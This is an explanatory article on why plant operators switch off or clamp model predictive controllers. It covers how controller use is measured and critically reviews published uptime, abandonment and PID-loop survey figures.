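# Why plant operators switch off advanced process control

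## How plant control is layered and how operators take a controller out of service

Advanced process control (APC) is software that adjusts many settings of a refinery, chemical plant or mill at once to hold the process near its most profitable limits. It works above the simple controllers that each drive a single valve and below the people who decide what the plant should make. Operators, who run the plant in shifts from a control room, can switch the software off at any time. They often do, or they leave it on but restrict it until it can do very little. In *Switching off*, the control consultant Boder grants that they often have genuine reasons.

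Most APC in these industries is model predictive control (MPC), and when engineers complain that "the APC is off", operators have usually switched off an MPC controller. An MPC controller uses a dynamic model to predict the process, computes the best sequence of moves within limits, applies the first move and repeats. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, counted more than 4,600 applications from vendors' figures for 1999, and about two thirds of those they could classify were in refining. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, argues that well-arranged simple controllers can also cope with limits that change and conflict.

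### From the valve to the production plan

The lowest layer of the hierarchy is the PID loop, named for the proportional, integral and derivative terms in its formula. About once a second, it compares one measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and usually moves one valve to reduce the difference.

MPC is the next layer up. It usually runs every 30 seconds to 2 minutes, according to Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou in *MPC*. It mostly sends new setpoints to the PID loops and rarely moves valves directly. Above it, real-time optimization (RTO) recalculates a unit's best steady operating point roughly every hour, and planning and scheduling operate over days.

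Real plants often lack some of these layers. *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists RTO as rarely used, MPC as much less common than people expected around 1990, and manual control as still common. Without RTO, the operator types the plan's targets and limits into the controller. Kern's *Advanced process control* mentions operating orders and word of mouth among the ways the plan is passed on.

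*Implementation of MPC on a Deethanizer at Kårstø Gas Plant* (Aske, Strand and Skogestad, 2005) describes an example, a distillation column at a Norwegian gas plant where the oil company Statoil installed MPC. The column separates ethane, which leaves at the top, from propane and heavier components, which leave at the bottom. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom. Vapour rises through 34 trays, a condenser at the top liquefies part of it, and some of that liquid runs back down the column as reflux. More reflux makes the top product purer, and more heat drives ethane out of the bottom product.

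Six PID loops hold the reflux flow, the temperature of the lowest tray, two liquid levels, the steam pressure and the column pressure. The MPC controller adjusts two of these loops' setpoints, which are its manipulated variables (MVs). Its controlled variables (CVs) are the variables it must hold at a target or within limits. Each limit on an MV or a CV is a constraint.

| Variable | Role | Target | Low limit | High limit |
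|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux flow setpoint | MV | none | 55,000 kg/h | 110,000 kg/h |
| Tray temperature setpoint | MV | none | 84.5 °C | 86.3 °C |
| Propane in the top product | CV | 1.2 mol% | none | 4 mol% |
| Ethane in the bottom product | CV | 1.2 mol% | none | 2.5 mol% |
| Output of the pressure controller | CV | none | 15% | 60% |

The last row is included because the pressure controller starts sending gas to the flare to be burned above 65% output. The advanced process controller also reads the feed rate, a disturbance variable, meaning one it can allow for but not change. The table has no constraint on the pressure drop across the trays because this column had no instrument to measure it. That pressure drop is a good warning of flooding, in which too much vapour causes liquid to build up in the column.

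### One cycle of the controller

At the start of each cycle, the software reads the MVs, CVs and disturbances, along with flags that show which sensors and PID loops are working. On the Kårstø column, the analyzers give a purity reading only every ten minutes and are sometimes out for maintenance, so the software estimates both purities from tray temperatures. Such an estimate is called an inferential, or soft sensor.

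The controller then corrects for the difference between the measured value, $y_k^m$, and the value the model predicted for this moment, $y_k$, by adding $b_k = y_k^m - y_k$ to every future prediction. If the model predicted 1.2 mol% propane and the reading is 1.4, all later predictions rise by 0.2. This assumes that the error comes from a sudden step that will last forever. Strand and Sagli (2003), in *MPC in Statoil*, concede that this assumption will hardly ever be true and that it can make recovery from a disturbance unacceptably slow.

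The software then works out which variables are available in this cycle and computes where the process should settle. Many products compute this target with a linear program, which maximizes a linear measure of profit within the limits. The solution lies at a corner where constraints meet, and noise or model error can make it jump to another corner. The solution to a quadratic program, whose objective contains squared terms, need not lie at a corner, and the targets tend to move less.

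The controller has to coordinate its moves. Suppose a change in the feed raises ethane in the bottom product by 0.2 mol%. Based on the gains Aske and colleagues found in their step tests, raising the temperature setpoint by 0.26 °C would offset this but also raise propane in the top product by nearly 0.9 mol%. Correcting the bottom product without changing the top requires raising the temperature by about 0.30 °C and the reflux by about 2,900 kg/h. Both changes exceed the controller's limits for one move (0.15 °C and 2,000 kg/h), so it has to spread them over multiple moves.

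The general form of this calculation, in Qin and Badgwell's notation with squared penalties, is to minimize

$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{P}\left(\lVert e^{y}_{k+j}\rVert^2_{Q_j}+\lVert s_j\rVert^2_{T}\right)+\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\left(\lVert e^{u}_{k+j}\rVert^2_{R_j}+\lVert \Delta u_{k+j}\rVert^2_{S_j}\right)$$

while obeying the process model and the limits

$$y_{\min}-s_j\le y_{k+j}\le y_{\max}+s_j,\qquad s_j\ge 0,$$

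$$u_{\min}\le u_{k+j}\le u_{\max},\qquad \Delta u_{\min}\le \Delta u_{k+j}\le \Delta u_{\max}.$$

Here $k$ is the present interval and $j$ counts intervals ahead. The vector $y$ holds the CVs and $u$ holds the MVs. The prediction horizon $P$ is how far ahead the software checks the CVs, and the control horizon $M$ is how many future moves it plans. The gap between a predicted CV and its desired path is $e^y$, the gap between an MV and its steady-state target is $e^u$, and the size of a move is $\Delta u$. The slack $s_j$ is how far a CV goes past a limit. Engineers choose the weights $Q_j$, $T$, $R_j$ and $S_j$, and $\lVert x\rVert^2_Q$ means $x^{\mathsf T}Qx$, a weighted sum of squares. A larger $S_j$ makes the controller gentler and slower.

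Some limits are firmer than others. The software must keep each MV within its limits, but it may let a CV cross a limit, subject to a penalty in its calculations. Statoil's software also ranks limits and targets, with MV limits first and then CV targets and limits in an order that engineers set. At Kårstø, the limits on the pressure controller and on impurities rank above the two purity targets, so if the software predicts that the pressure controller will reach a limit, it lets the purities drift off target.

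The plan may extend two or three hours ahead, but the controller sends out only the first move. A minute later it measures again and recomputes the whole plan.

### What companies get for their money

A steadier process earns little by itself. The profit comes when somebody uses the steadiness to move the average closer to a limit. Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, give the usual estimate of how far it can move if the process is to break the limit no more often than before:

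$$\Delta \bar X=\left(1-\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_B}\right)\left(X_L-\bar X_B\right)$$

$X_L$ is the limit, $\bar X_B$ is the old average, and $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_C$ are the standard deviations before and after the improvement. They tried the formula on a column that concentrates ethanol to a minimum of 74% by weight. Better control cut the standard deviation from 2.495 to 0.263 points, and the average fell from 79.82% to 74.54%, close to the predicted 74.62%. The product was below the minimum about 4% of the time in both periods. They attributed the close match partly to luck in how the data were distributed, and the test was short, with four hours of old operation compared against ninety minutes of new. The old operation was also easy to improve on because somebody was adjusting the composition by hand. The improvement came from better simple loops, without MPC.

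At Kårstø, operation became steadier, but the plant had not yet gained most of the possible profit. Over 20 days of data, the standard deviation of impurities fell by 46% at the top and 56% at the bottom, and flaring became less frequent. But nobody had yet moved the targets, although there was room for another 1 to 1.5 mol% of impurity, and steam use per unit of feed fell by only 2%. Strand and Sagli report that Statoil's MPC projects typically paid for themselves in two to four months, but they add that the company rarely did a rigorous profit calculation afterwards, so that figure is closer to an informed estimate than a measurement.

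### What the operator can take away

Before MPC, the Kårstø operators had to find the right combination of reflux flow and temperature themselves, and they reset it several times a shift as the feed changed. Kern writes that operators working by hand generally keep the process farther from its constraints than software would, and move it less often. Once MPC is running, their job becomes to supervise it and set its limits.

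Operators keep wide powers over the controller. In Statoil's system they can activate or deactivate variables and change setpoints and limits, while tuning requires a higher level of access. Boder writes that operators have the final say on most sites. A few sites lock most of the limits, leaving operators little more than the on/off switch. Disengagement here means any operator action that removes authority from the controller, of which switching it off is the most visible.

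When an operator switches the whole controller off, the PID loops keep running. On the column, reflux and temperature stay at their last setpoints, and the levels and pressure hold. But the loops are no longer coordinated, and the operator has to handle the next change in the feed. Some plants configure a different arrangement of PID loops as a fallback. ABB, which supplies such systems, found that customers commonly wanted one button that would let them run exactly as before. This is a reasonable request, but the button also makes it very easy to stop using the controller. Boder adds that operators often turn off the entire controller when one part has a fault, so more good control is lost each time if the controller is large.

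Dropping a single variable is more selective. If the operator drops a CV, the software stops controlling it. If the operator drops an MV, the software can no longer move it and treats it as a disturbance. This is sometimes sensible. On a user forum run by the vendor Emerson, John asked in *disable constraint variable in mpc pro* how to suspend the emissions constraints on a fired heater for the roughly five minutes the stack analyzer takes to calibrate itself, because a frozen reading could mislead the controller. But dropping one variable can also disable others. Engineers at Kårstø tied bottom purity to the temperature setpoint and top purity to reflux, and marked all four as critical. If an operator deactivates bottom purity, the controller can no longer move the temperature setpoint either, and it continues to control top purity with reflux alone.

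Clamping is harder to see. The operator leaves the controller on but narrows its limits until it can hardly move. Darby and colleagues call this "pinching" and say operators do it when a controller performs badly or they do not understand it. If a Kårstø operator sets the reflux limits to 94,000 and 95,000 kg/h, the controller keeps less than 2% of its original range. The correction worked out above needed 2,900 kg/h of extra reflux, but at most 1,000 kg/h is now available. Because MV limits take priority over product quality, the software stays within the narrow band and lets the purities move off target. The display still shows the controller as on, and the time still counts toward its service factor, the share of available operating time during which it is switched on. Boder calls clamping the most common problem he has seen with these controllers. At one refinery he found an optimizer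 switched off and nearly every basic controller beneath it constrained. Operators had gradually tightened the limits until the optimizer had no room to make changes.

An operator can also switch a PID loop under the MPC to manual, and the valve then stays where the operator leaves it. This removes more control than the other actions do, because the loop's second-by-second correction stops along with the MPC's coordination. It can also invalidate the MPC's model. In Control Global's example of another column, a tray-temperature loop normally adjusts the reflux. With that loop in manual, the MPC has to move the reflux valve itself and needs a different model to predict the result.

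### When the software switches itself off

Some apparent disengagements involve no operator decision. The software turns itself off when a programmed condition is met, which engineers call shedding. Two of the leading products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, DMC-plus and RMPCT, turn off at once if a CV marked as critical fails. If a less important CV fails, they substitute the model's prediction and continue, and RMPCT eventually drops the variable. DMC-plus also shuts down when its planned moves would end too far from the steady-state target, or when it cannot find a way to stop a liquid level from rising or falling indefinitely. A large disturbance can cause the latter, so the controller may shut down just when the operator is busiest.

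PID loops also shed. Yokogawa's *A5.15 manual fallback, A5.16 auto fallback, A5.17 mode shedding upon computer failure* describes a loop that leaves computer control when the setpoint sent by the computer goes bad, and that applies a time limit for renewing the setpoint. Siemens' *Multivariable Model Predictive Control* (2009) describes an MPC arrangement in which the controller follows the actual process value while the link to a PID loop is cut.

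A plain on/off record doesn't distinguish between an operator turning the controller off and the program shedding. After a shed, the operator still decides whether to turn the controller back on, but sometimes no one knows that a decision is needed. Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* describes a fired heater whose control loop went to manual during a busy startup without anyone noticing. The loop held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising.

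## How controller use is measured and what the published figures show

A plant that wants to know whether its operators use a controller usually starts with the on/off record. Dividing the hours the controller was on by the hours it could have been on gives the service factor:

$$\text{service factor}=\frac{T_{\text{on}}}{T_{\text{available}}}$$

David Shook wrote in *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) that engineers most often rely on this number, along with operators' comments, to decide whether a controller needs maintenance. The number is easy to collect and to explain to a manager, but it counts a clamped controller as fully in use.

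Effective utilization is an attempt to fix that. For each hour the controller is on, it includes only the MVs the controller can really move:

$$\text{effective utilization}=\frac{1}{T_{\text{available}}}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{on}}\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_{i,t}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i}$$

The outer sum runs over the hours $t$ when the controller is on, and $N$ is the controller's number of MVs. The term $f_{i,t}$ is 1 if MV $i$ is free to move in that hour and 0 if an operator has dropped or clamped it, and $w_i$ is the weight the plant gives that MV. If the weights are equal, effective utilization is the service factor multiplied by the average fraction of MVs that are free while the controller is on.

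Suppose a unit runs for 700 hours in a 31-day month and is down for the other 44. Its controller is on for 665 of the 700 hours, so the service factor is 95%. The controller has ten MVs. On average, operators have dropped one of them and clamped seven, which leaves two free to move. Effective utilization is 0.95 × 2/10 = 19%. Other ways of counting the same month give other answers:

| What the plant counts | Result |
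|---|---|
| Hours on, out of the hours the unit ran | 95% |
| Hours on, out of all hours in the month | 89% |
| MVs in service, with clamped ones included | 86% |
| MVs free to move, weighted by profit, if the two free ones carry half of it | 48% |
| MVs free to move, all weighted equally | 19% |
| MVs free to move, weighted by profit, if the two free ones carry 5% of it | 5% |

### Choices that change the result

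It is fair to leave out the 44 hours of downtime, since a unit that isn't running can't be controlled. Startups are a similar case. Desborough and Miller note in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* that plants don't usually run MPC during startup or shutdown, because it often works only over a limited range of rates. But each further exclusion tends to raise the service factor. If the site decides that 20 of the 35 hours off were an upset and excludes them, the service factor rises from 95% to 665/680, or 98%, although the controller was on for the same number of hours. The excluded hours may also be when the operator most needed help.

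Choosing the weights is harder. Equal weights are simple, but they make a minor cooling-water flow count as much as the feed rate. Weights based on profit better reflect what the owner cares about, but they change with prices and with which constraints are active, so the plant would have to keep recalculating them.

The hardest choice is which MVs to count as clamped, because a controller that is working well may also hold several MVs at their limits. A linear program settles at a corner where constraints meet, so a measure that treated those MVs as unused would penalize good optimization. A better method is to compare the present limits with the ones engineers set at commissioning. On the Kårstø column, 110,000 kg/h may be the most profitable reflux rate, while the 1,000 kg/h band in the earlier example is clearly a clamp.

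A plant can also give partial credit by letting $f_{i,t}$ be the fraction of the original range that remains. Reflux confined to that band would then score about 2%. This is still a rough measure, because the loss also depends on where the best operating point lies. A narrow band that contains this point causes no loss until conditions change, while a fairly wide band can still be expensive if the point lies just outside it. The width of the limits also doesn't show why an operator narrowed them. A pump may be out of service, for example, and then the tighter limit is real and the controller should stay within it.

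Counting only MVs also misses clamps on the CVs. Suppose a controller has ten free MVs and operators have clamped eight CVs to single values. If the CVs are independent, each clamped CV uses up one degree of freedom, so two remain for optimization. Clamping two more leaves none, even though every MV still has its full range.

### The cracker whose optimizer had nothing left to do

Both kinds of clamping occurred at the refinery where Boder found an optimizer that had been off for quite a while. The optimizer was for a fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into gasoline and lighter products. Under it, separate controllers ran the reactor, the regenerator that burns carbon off the catalyst, the debutanizer and several other distillation columns.

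Operators had clamped the high and low limits of most of the flows, temperatures and pressures that the controllers could move. They had also tightened many of the CV limits, which on a unit like this can cover product analyses, valve positions and the pressure differences that warn of flooding. Boder compares the result to a kind of setpoint control, in which the software just holds the numbers that operators type in.

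This can happen without anyone deciding to disable the optimizer. An operator tightens a limit to get through a bad night, the next shift leaves it there, and a month later somebody tightens another. Boder gives no service factors for the unit, but if the controllers under the optimizer stayed on, their service factors would have looked high throughout. An engineer would have had to check the limits one by one to find the problem, and even then might not have known which were set for a good reason.

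The boundary between clamped and off is not always clear either. McKinsey, the management consultancy, has published two accounts of what appears to be the same zinc smelter, where molten slag freezes and halts operations if it cools too much. In *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* (2020), the operators set overly conservative temperature limits. In *AI* (2023), they distrusted the controllers and ran the temperature by hand with a large safety margin. The service factor could be high in the first account and would be low in the second, but the waste is the same in both because the furnace runs hotter than it needs to. After the company reworked its controls, the average temperature fell by 22 °C.

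Some applications have no meaningful service factor. Milosevic, Polster and colleagues (2013), in *Using APC in refinery energy systems*, describe how Total's refinery at Leuna deliberately uses some of its software to advise operators. The software calculates the best setpoint for a distillation column, and the operator keeps the column as close to it as is practical. A log of automatic control would record no use of this software, even if operators followed its advice all day.

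### Other ways to measure whether a controller is useful

Kern proposes judging a controller by how much its MVs move. In *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls*, published in Control Engineering, he argues that CVs are a poor basis for this because many other things affect them, including other people's efforts to optimize the same variables. MV movement shows more clearly what the controller itself contributes. He would also measure how often operators step in by counting the setpoints, outputs and modes they change per hour, and would have the industry adopt a guideline for that number, as it has for alarms.

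Kern invented a rival method of multivariable control that works without process models, so he has a commercial reason to criticize the usual model-based methods. His point about CVs is still sound. MV movement is also an imperfect measure of controller use, because a badly tuned controller that swings its MVs back and forth moves them a lot, while a good one hardly moves them when there are few disturbances.

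Measures of control quality developed for PID loops don't transfer well to MPC either. A common benchmark compares a loop's variation with the smallest variation any controller could have achieved. Desborough and Miller point out that this has virtually no relevance to most MPC, because the main job of MPC is to push against limits rather than hold variables still. Ford (2009), in *APC — Productivity Tool or Shelfware?*, suggests plotting the standard deviation of the error in a key controlled quality and investigating if it drifts upward over the long term. That would help an engineer look after one controller, but not compare two plants.

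An owner ultimately wants to know how much worse the plant runs without the controller. Shook recommends measuring how the controlled variables change when the controller is in and out of service. But operators don't switch it off at random. If they do so mostly during upsets, the upsets will make the off periods worse, and the comparison will exaggerate the controller's benefit. An owner could avoid this by switching the controller off on days chosen in advance, but would lose some profit.

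Domański (2020), in *Performance Assessment of Predictive Control*, surveys the many other methods researchers have produced and notes that they are hard to apply in practice because industrial MPC products generally don't let outsiders see their internal calculations. He concludes that plants need an objective method that doesn't depend on the vendor. According to Kern, most large users have improvised their own measurement tools, and no industry best practice has emerged. Two companies that report "uptime" or "utilization" may well be counting different things, and in the example above, two defensible definitions give results that differ by a factor of five.

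### Average uptime in the early 2000s

The two most specific published averages are also among the oldest. Shook reported in *Oil & Gas Journal* that APC uptime averaged 86% in a survey that Shell had mentioned, and 77% in a study of ethylene plants by Solomon, a benchmarking firm. He credited both figures to a 2002 article by den Bakker, Seppala and Snoeren in *Petroleum Technology Quarterly*, so they were at least four years old when he reported them. Shook doesn't make clear whether the survey covered only Shell's plants or also other companies', and he doesn't say how many controllers were included or how uptime was defined.

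Taken at face value, average uptimes of 86% and 77% mean that about 14% and 23% of the controllers, respectively, are off at a random moment. These figures are not far from a 2002 estimate by Desborough and Miller, who worked for the control supplier Honeywell, that "as many as 30%" of MPC controllers were inoperative. They wrote that operators had made a similar number effectively inoperative by clamping their limits. If both estimates are right, up to 60% of controllers were doing little or nothing.

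"As many as" gives an upper limit, and it is unclear what the two of them counted. They describe a sample of 26,000 PID loops and explain how they graded each one, but they give neither a sample nor a method for MPC. Honeywell also had a stake in the subject, since it sold both MPC and control monitoring. The 30% is probably best read as an informed guess by people who had seen many plants. It is still useful because it seems to be the only published estimate that separates controllers that are off from those that are on but clamped.

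Companies that are proud of their controllers tend to give favorable but vague accounts of their use. *Implementation of Unit-Wide Advanced Process Control in An Ethylene Plant* (2008) describes the controllers at Shell's plant in Deer Park, Texas, which used software from Shell's own technology business. The paper's summary mentions very high uptime and adds that the controllers stay on while furnaces change over. This may well be true, but without an uptime figure, other plants can't compare their own results.

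### Where the 65% comes from

The most quoted figures concern abandonment. Shook's article divides MPC applications into four groups:

| Share of applications | Support they receive | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | not stated | fail within months of commissioning |
| 40% | inadequate support, no monitoring | fail within about three years |
| 25% | good support, no monitoring | keep delivering, but with reduced benefits |
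| 10% | adequate support, online monitoring | deliver increased benefits |

Shook cites no source for these shares. At the time he was chief technical officer of Matrikon, which sold monitoring software, and online monitoring is the only path in the table that leads to growing benefits. The outcomes also match the level of support suspiciously perfectly, since no well-supported application fails and no neglected one survives. A count of real plants would surely include some exceptions. The table looks more like what Shook expected to happen, with rough percentages attached, than a set of results.

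It is also hard to reconcile with the 86% average in the same article. If 65 of 100 controllers fail for good and the other 35 have an average uptime of 86%, the average over all 100 is only 30%. So if abandonment is anywhere near as common as the table implies, either the 86% leaves out the abandoned controllers or plants revive most of them. Both are plausible. A company has little reason to keep logging a controller it has given up on, and Shook writes that some controllers are shut down and recommissioned several times. Either way, the average uptime describes the controllers that a company still counts, which are likely to be the better ones.

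A similar number appeared in 2020, when Stephen Mayo, Russell Rhinehart and Sundararajan Madihally wrote in Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* that, without regular model maintenance, about 65% of projects are turned off in the second and third years. They cite Shook's article, a private communication from 2018, and a 2008 report by ARC Advisory Group, a market research firm.

Since 25% and 40% add up to 65%, this is very likely Shook's estimate retold, though the other two sources might contain the same number independently. If Shook is the origin, the meaning has changed. His 65% was a share of all applications, while the later figure is a share of those without regular maintenance. In his table, every application with inadequate support and no monitoring fails, so the failure rate for neglected controllers would be 100%. The timing also changed, because Shook estimated that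 a quarter of applications fail within months, well before the second year. And "fail" became "turned off", although a controller can also fail by staying on and achieving nothing.

Mayo and his coauthors have put the claim in other ways. Mayo, Rhinehart and Madihally wrote in *APC maintenance scheduling*, published four months earlier, that after 18 to 24 months more than half of installations have either been removed or perform no better than before the project. Mayo's dissertation, *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, gives a typical reported lifespan of 18 to 48 months. These statements don't strictly contradict one another, but they describe different events over different periods, so someone planning a maintenance budget would get a different answer from each.

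The Control Global article estimates that better maintenance would be worth $56 billion a year to the world's chemical industry. It multiplies $4 trillion of annual sales by an assumed 35% of capacity that lacks working APC and an assumed 4% gain in output. The article leads into this calculation with the 65% figure but doesn't use it. The $56 billion is extra sales, not extra profit, and the estimate assumes that customers would buy the additional product at the same price.

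### Why so many estimates are close to half

Several other authors arrive at figures around one half, and it is tempting to treat their agreement as confirmation. They include Friedman, in *Audit your APC applications*, a consultant who specializes in inferentials and calls himself one of the industry's first whistleblowers. TAPPI's *How to Keep Advanced Process Controls (APCs) operational longer than 24-months* is the announcement of a paper-industry webinar, and one of the presenters works for BTG, a supplier to paper mills. Honeywell's *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (2019) advertises a white paper and cites a survey of APC users without giving its size. But these figures are not all shares of the same thing:

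| Source | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Oil & Gas Journal | 50% | the original value, still delivered within three years |
| Friedman | half | all applications, which "do not work" |
| Honeywell | 30–50% | the benefits, lost within three years |
| Mayo and colleagues | more than half | installations, removed or no better than before after 18–24 months |
| TAPPI | over 50% | all APCs in all industries, turned off within 24 months |

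A plant whose controllers have each lost half their value needs to retune and update them, whereas a plant that has lost half its controllers has a lot of unused software. The two can look the same in a company's accounts, which may be how one claim turns into the other. The figures may also not be independent. Shook cites a 2003 conference paper for the claim that half the value is lost, and the TAPPI announcement makes a claim close to that of Mayo and colleagues but cites no source.

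Some engineers reach the same general conclusion without giving a number. Ford, who worked for a company that installs control systems, wrote that a "large, bothersome portion" of MPC controllers had fallen into disuse. Milosevic and colleagues quote two other engineers, Jubien and McIlwain, who thought in 2009 that poorly performing APC applications probably outnumbered good ones. They were judging performance rather than use, so most of those controllers could still have been on.

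Many people who work inside plants agree that the problem is large, which is some evidence that it is. But most of them also earn their living by repairing or replacing controllers, and plants rarely call in a consultant when a controller is working well. Even an honest consultant would therefore see a disproportionate share of failures. The plants that publish success stories are just as unrepresentative, but they make the problem look smaller.

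### Figures since 2020

The most dramatic recent figure comes from a 2020 McKinsey article, which states that "in some cases" less than 10% of installed APCs are "activated or optimized". McKinsey's 2023 article promoting AI for process plants changes this to less than 10% that "remain active and maintained", again only in some cases. The first wording implies that more than 90% are neither activated nor optimized, and therefore off, whereas under the second, most of the rest could be running without much care. The 2023 article cites the 2020 one in the same passage, so the second figure is probably the first reworded and not a new measurement.

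Neither article specifies a sample, so "in some cases" might mean two sites or twenty, and McKinsey sells the kind of improvement programme that both articles recommend. Its APC category includes rule-based controllers that imitate human operators as well as MPC. An installed controller has also not necessarily been commissioned. At one North American pulp and paper mill that McKinsey describes, most operators ran the process by hand because they had little faith in the controllers, but several of the controllers had never been properly set up. A low figure for active controllers therefore reflects unfinished projects as well as those that operators rejected.

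Others have drawn overly broad conclusions from the 10% figure. *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing*, a page from Mipac, an automation company that repairs such systems, keeps the caveat that the figure applies to "some industrial companies". But the next sentence of its takeaways calls sustained underperformance "an industry-wide pattern", which a figure for some companies cannot establish.

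McKinsey also treats utilization below 80% as a warning sign. The average ethylene plant in the Solomon study, at 77%, falls below that threshold, but the comparison may mean little because McKinsey doesn't define utilization. The controller in the worked example has a utilization of either 95% or 19%, depending on the definition.

No named company or independent body seems to have published service factors between 2020 and 2026 for a stated number of controllers, with its definition explained and abandoned controllers included. Companies have the data, since their systems log controller use, but they have little reason to publish numbers that could embarrass them or help a competitor. Neutral industry surveys can also fall short. *Support Practices for Advanced Process Control Part 2* (2010), for example, presents a questionnaire for ethylene producers that measures APC effectiveness by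 asking the senior engineer who maintains it. That engineer knows the controller best but is also judging their own work.

In the early 2000s, at plants that kept records, controllers were probably off for roughly a seventh to a quarter of the time. Clamping added to this, perhaps by as much again, though that amount comes from a single unexplained estimate. Claims that half or two thirds of all controllers fall out of use within two or three years may be right for neglected ones, but nobody has published a count that shows it. These figures can't be used to tell whether the situation has improved since, because no two of them apply the same definition at different dates.

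### Uptime as a management target

Service factor becomes less reliable when managers start to reward it. An operator who distrusts a controller, but whose supervisor asks every morning why it was off, can switch it on and clamp it so that it can't change anything. The service factor then goes up while the process runs as before. No one knows how often this happens, because service factor counts a clamped controller as on.

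Engineers have a milder version of the same problem. Dhaliwal, in *Making APC Work*, writes that managers often track a controller's health with measures such as uptime, and that focusing on these can draw attention away from performance. The APC engineers he meets spend only 15 to 20% of their time on APC, so they will naturally look first at controllers with a low service factor and leave the ones that are on, even if a clamped controller at 98% is losing more money than a visibly failing one at 60%. A comparison of old and new approaches to APC in Hydrocarbon Processing (2021) went further and described simple service factor as misleading and widely discredited, though it was arguing for the new approach.

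The service factor is still worth recording, because a controller that is off does nothing. It works best alongside a record of dropped variables and changed limits, preferably with the operator's reason for each change. Sites that lock most limits also make the service factor more informative, because an operator who dislikes what the controller is doing has to switch it off. Boder points out that this forces the engineers to deal with the problem properly. Such a site may well report a lower service factor than one whose operators clamp limits freely, and still get more out of its controllers.

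## Basic control loops left in manual

An MPC controller can't use a variable whose PID loop no longer accepts setpoints from it, even if operators leave all the controller's limits wide open. If a Kårstø operator put the tray-temperature loop in manual, the MPC would lose one of its two MVs.

A PID loop has two main modes besides manual. In automatic, the operator types in the setpoint, and in cascade, another controller, such as an MPC, supplies it. Real systems often have more modes, and *Towards Standardising PID Controllers in the Process Industry* (Bauer, Sundström and colleagues, 2026) describes an ABB system with six. Valmet, a supplier to the paper industry, observes that when instruments or valves perform badly, staff typically move a loop from cascade to automatic or from automatic to manual. Either change leaves the MPC with one fewer MV, although a loop in automatic still regulates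 the process.

A controller can remain in automatic while doing nothing because the loop it sends setpoints to is in the wrong mode, as Brian Sullivan of the engineering company Lummus Technology points out in a 2020 troubleshooting guide for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. A count based only on displayed modes would record that controller as in use.

Losses in basic loops add up quickly. If an MPC has ten MVs and each one's loop is unavailable 14% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are available only 22% of the time. If each is unavailable 36% of the time, all ten are available about 1% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the surveys below give 14% and 36% as shares of loops, not of time. Real MPCs should do better because the loops under them get more attention. Desborough and Miller write that engineers often ignore a basic loop unless an operator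 reports a problem or the loop is part of an MPC application.

A badly tuned loop can also harm the MPC while in automatic. In 1998, BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland upgraded the MPC on its hydrocracker, whose reactors give off a lot of heat as they break down heavy oil. That year a temperature oscillation appeared in one reactor and spread to the distillation columns. The MPC for reactor temperature was often fully constrained, and the optimizer that maximizes feed couldn't run safely. Four key PID loops were badly tuned. Engineers retuned them, updated a few of the MPC's models and changed some temperature limits, and throughput rose once they turned the optimizer on. They made these changes together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from retuning the PID loops.

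Sullivan thinks this happens more widely, and that some of the benefit that companies credit to advanced control comes from repairing basic loops during the project.

### Forty years of counting loops

The oldest count is from a large pulp and paper mill in the mid-1980s. *PID Advances in Industrial Control*, a 2012 conference paper by Blevins from the control supplier Emerson, reports the count, which was made by hand soon after the mill installed a new control system. Of 673 loops, 440 (65%) were in their normal mode, ranging from 76% in the bleach plant to 56% in the paper mill. A single count like this can't show whether a loop had been in manual for ten minutes or for years. The company formed a team to fix the faulty instruments and valves, and two years later the mill set a production record.

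The most influential figures come from David Ender, president of the control company Techmation, who wrote in 1993 that more than 30% of PID controllers at a typical plant ran in manual. He also wrote that 65% were badly tuned, or deliberately detuned to hide other faults. Nash (2020), in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, says Ender drew on projects at hundreds of plants, but calls the findings anecdotal because the software to analyze so many loops didn't yet exist. Plants that hire a control company are also more likely to have control problems. Desborough and Miller cite Ender and Bialkowski, who also wrote in 1993, for the claim that only about a third of industrial controllers perform acceptably.

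According to Landi, a control engineer in Pisa, Techmation and others found that more than 30% of loops make the process more variable than manual control does, so an operator who switches one of those loops to manual improves the process. Landi also cites Van Overschee and De Moor, who reported that 30% of PID controllers were in manual and that 25% of those in automatic still had the factory default tuning.

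Honeywell's survey of 26,000 loops, which Desborough and Miller describe, was far larger and had a stated method. Over two years, the company collected data from many continuous process industries. Its software graded each loop by how much it oscillated and by how its variation compared with the smallest theoretically possible, with separate standards for flows, pressures, levels and other measurements. The results were:

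| Grade | Share of loops |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% |
| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Open loop | 36% |

In the last row, Honeywell counted a loop as open if, for more than 30% of the data, the loop was in manual or its output was saturated, meaning stuck at a limit. This definition is broader than the share of loops in manual, which is how people often read the figure. A loop that spent two thirds of its time in automatic could count as open. So could a loop that no operator had touched, if its valve was fully open for long enough. Some open loops were meant to be in manual, such as a bypass flow controller that the plant uses only at startup. Desborough and Miller add that many of the loops in manual were obsolete or had an operability problem that prevented automatic control.

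The same paper also reports that "almost thirty percent" of the sampled controllers were in open loop because the operator had intervened. It doesn't explain the difference from 36%. The lower number may leave out the saturated loops or come from an earlier version of the sample. Either way, 36% overestimates the share of loops that operators had put in manual against the design.

Blevins's second snapshot, which he called recent in 2012, covers seven areas of a petrochemical complex. Use of the loops ranged from 48% in the catalytic cracker to 77.5% in the ethylene plant. Across all 4,358 loops, it averaged 64%, almost the same as in the paper mill 25 years earlier.

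In 2020, Nash reported a much better result, using anonymized data from 116 plants. Only 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode, and another 5% were outside it occasionally. The plants belonged to customers of Control Station, which sells software for monitoring PID loops and where Nash is president.

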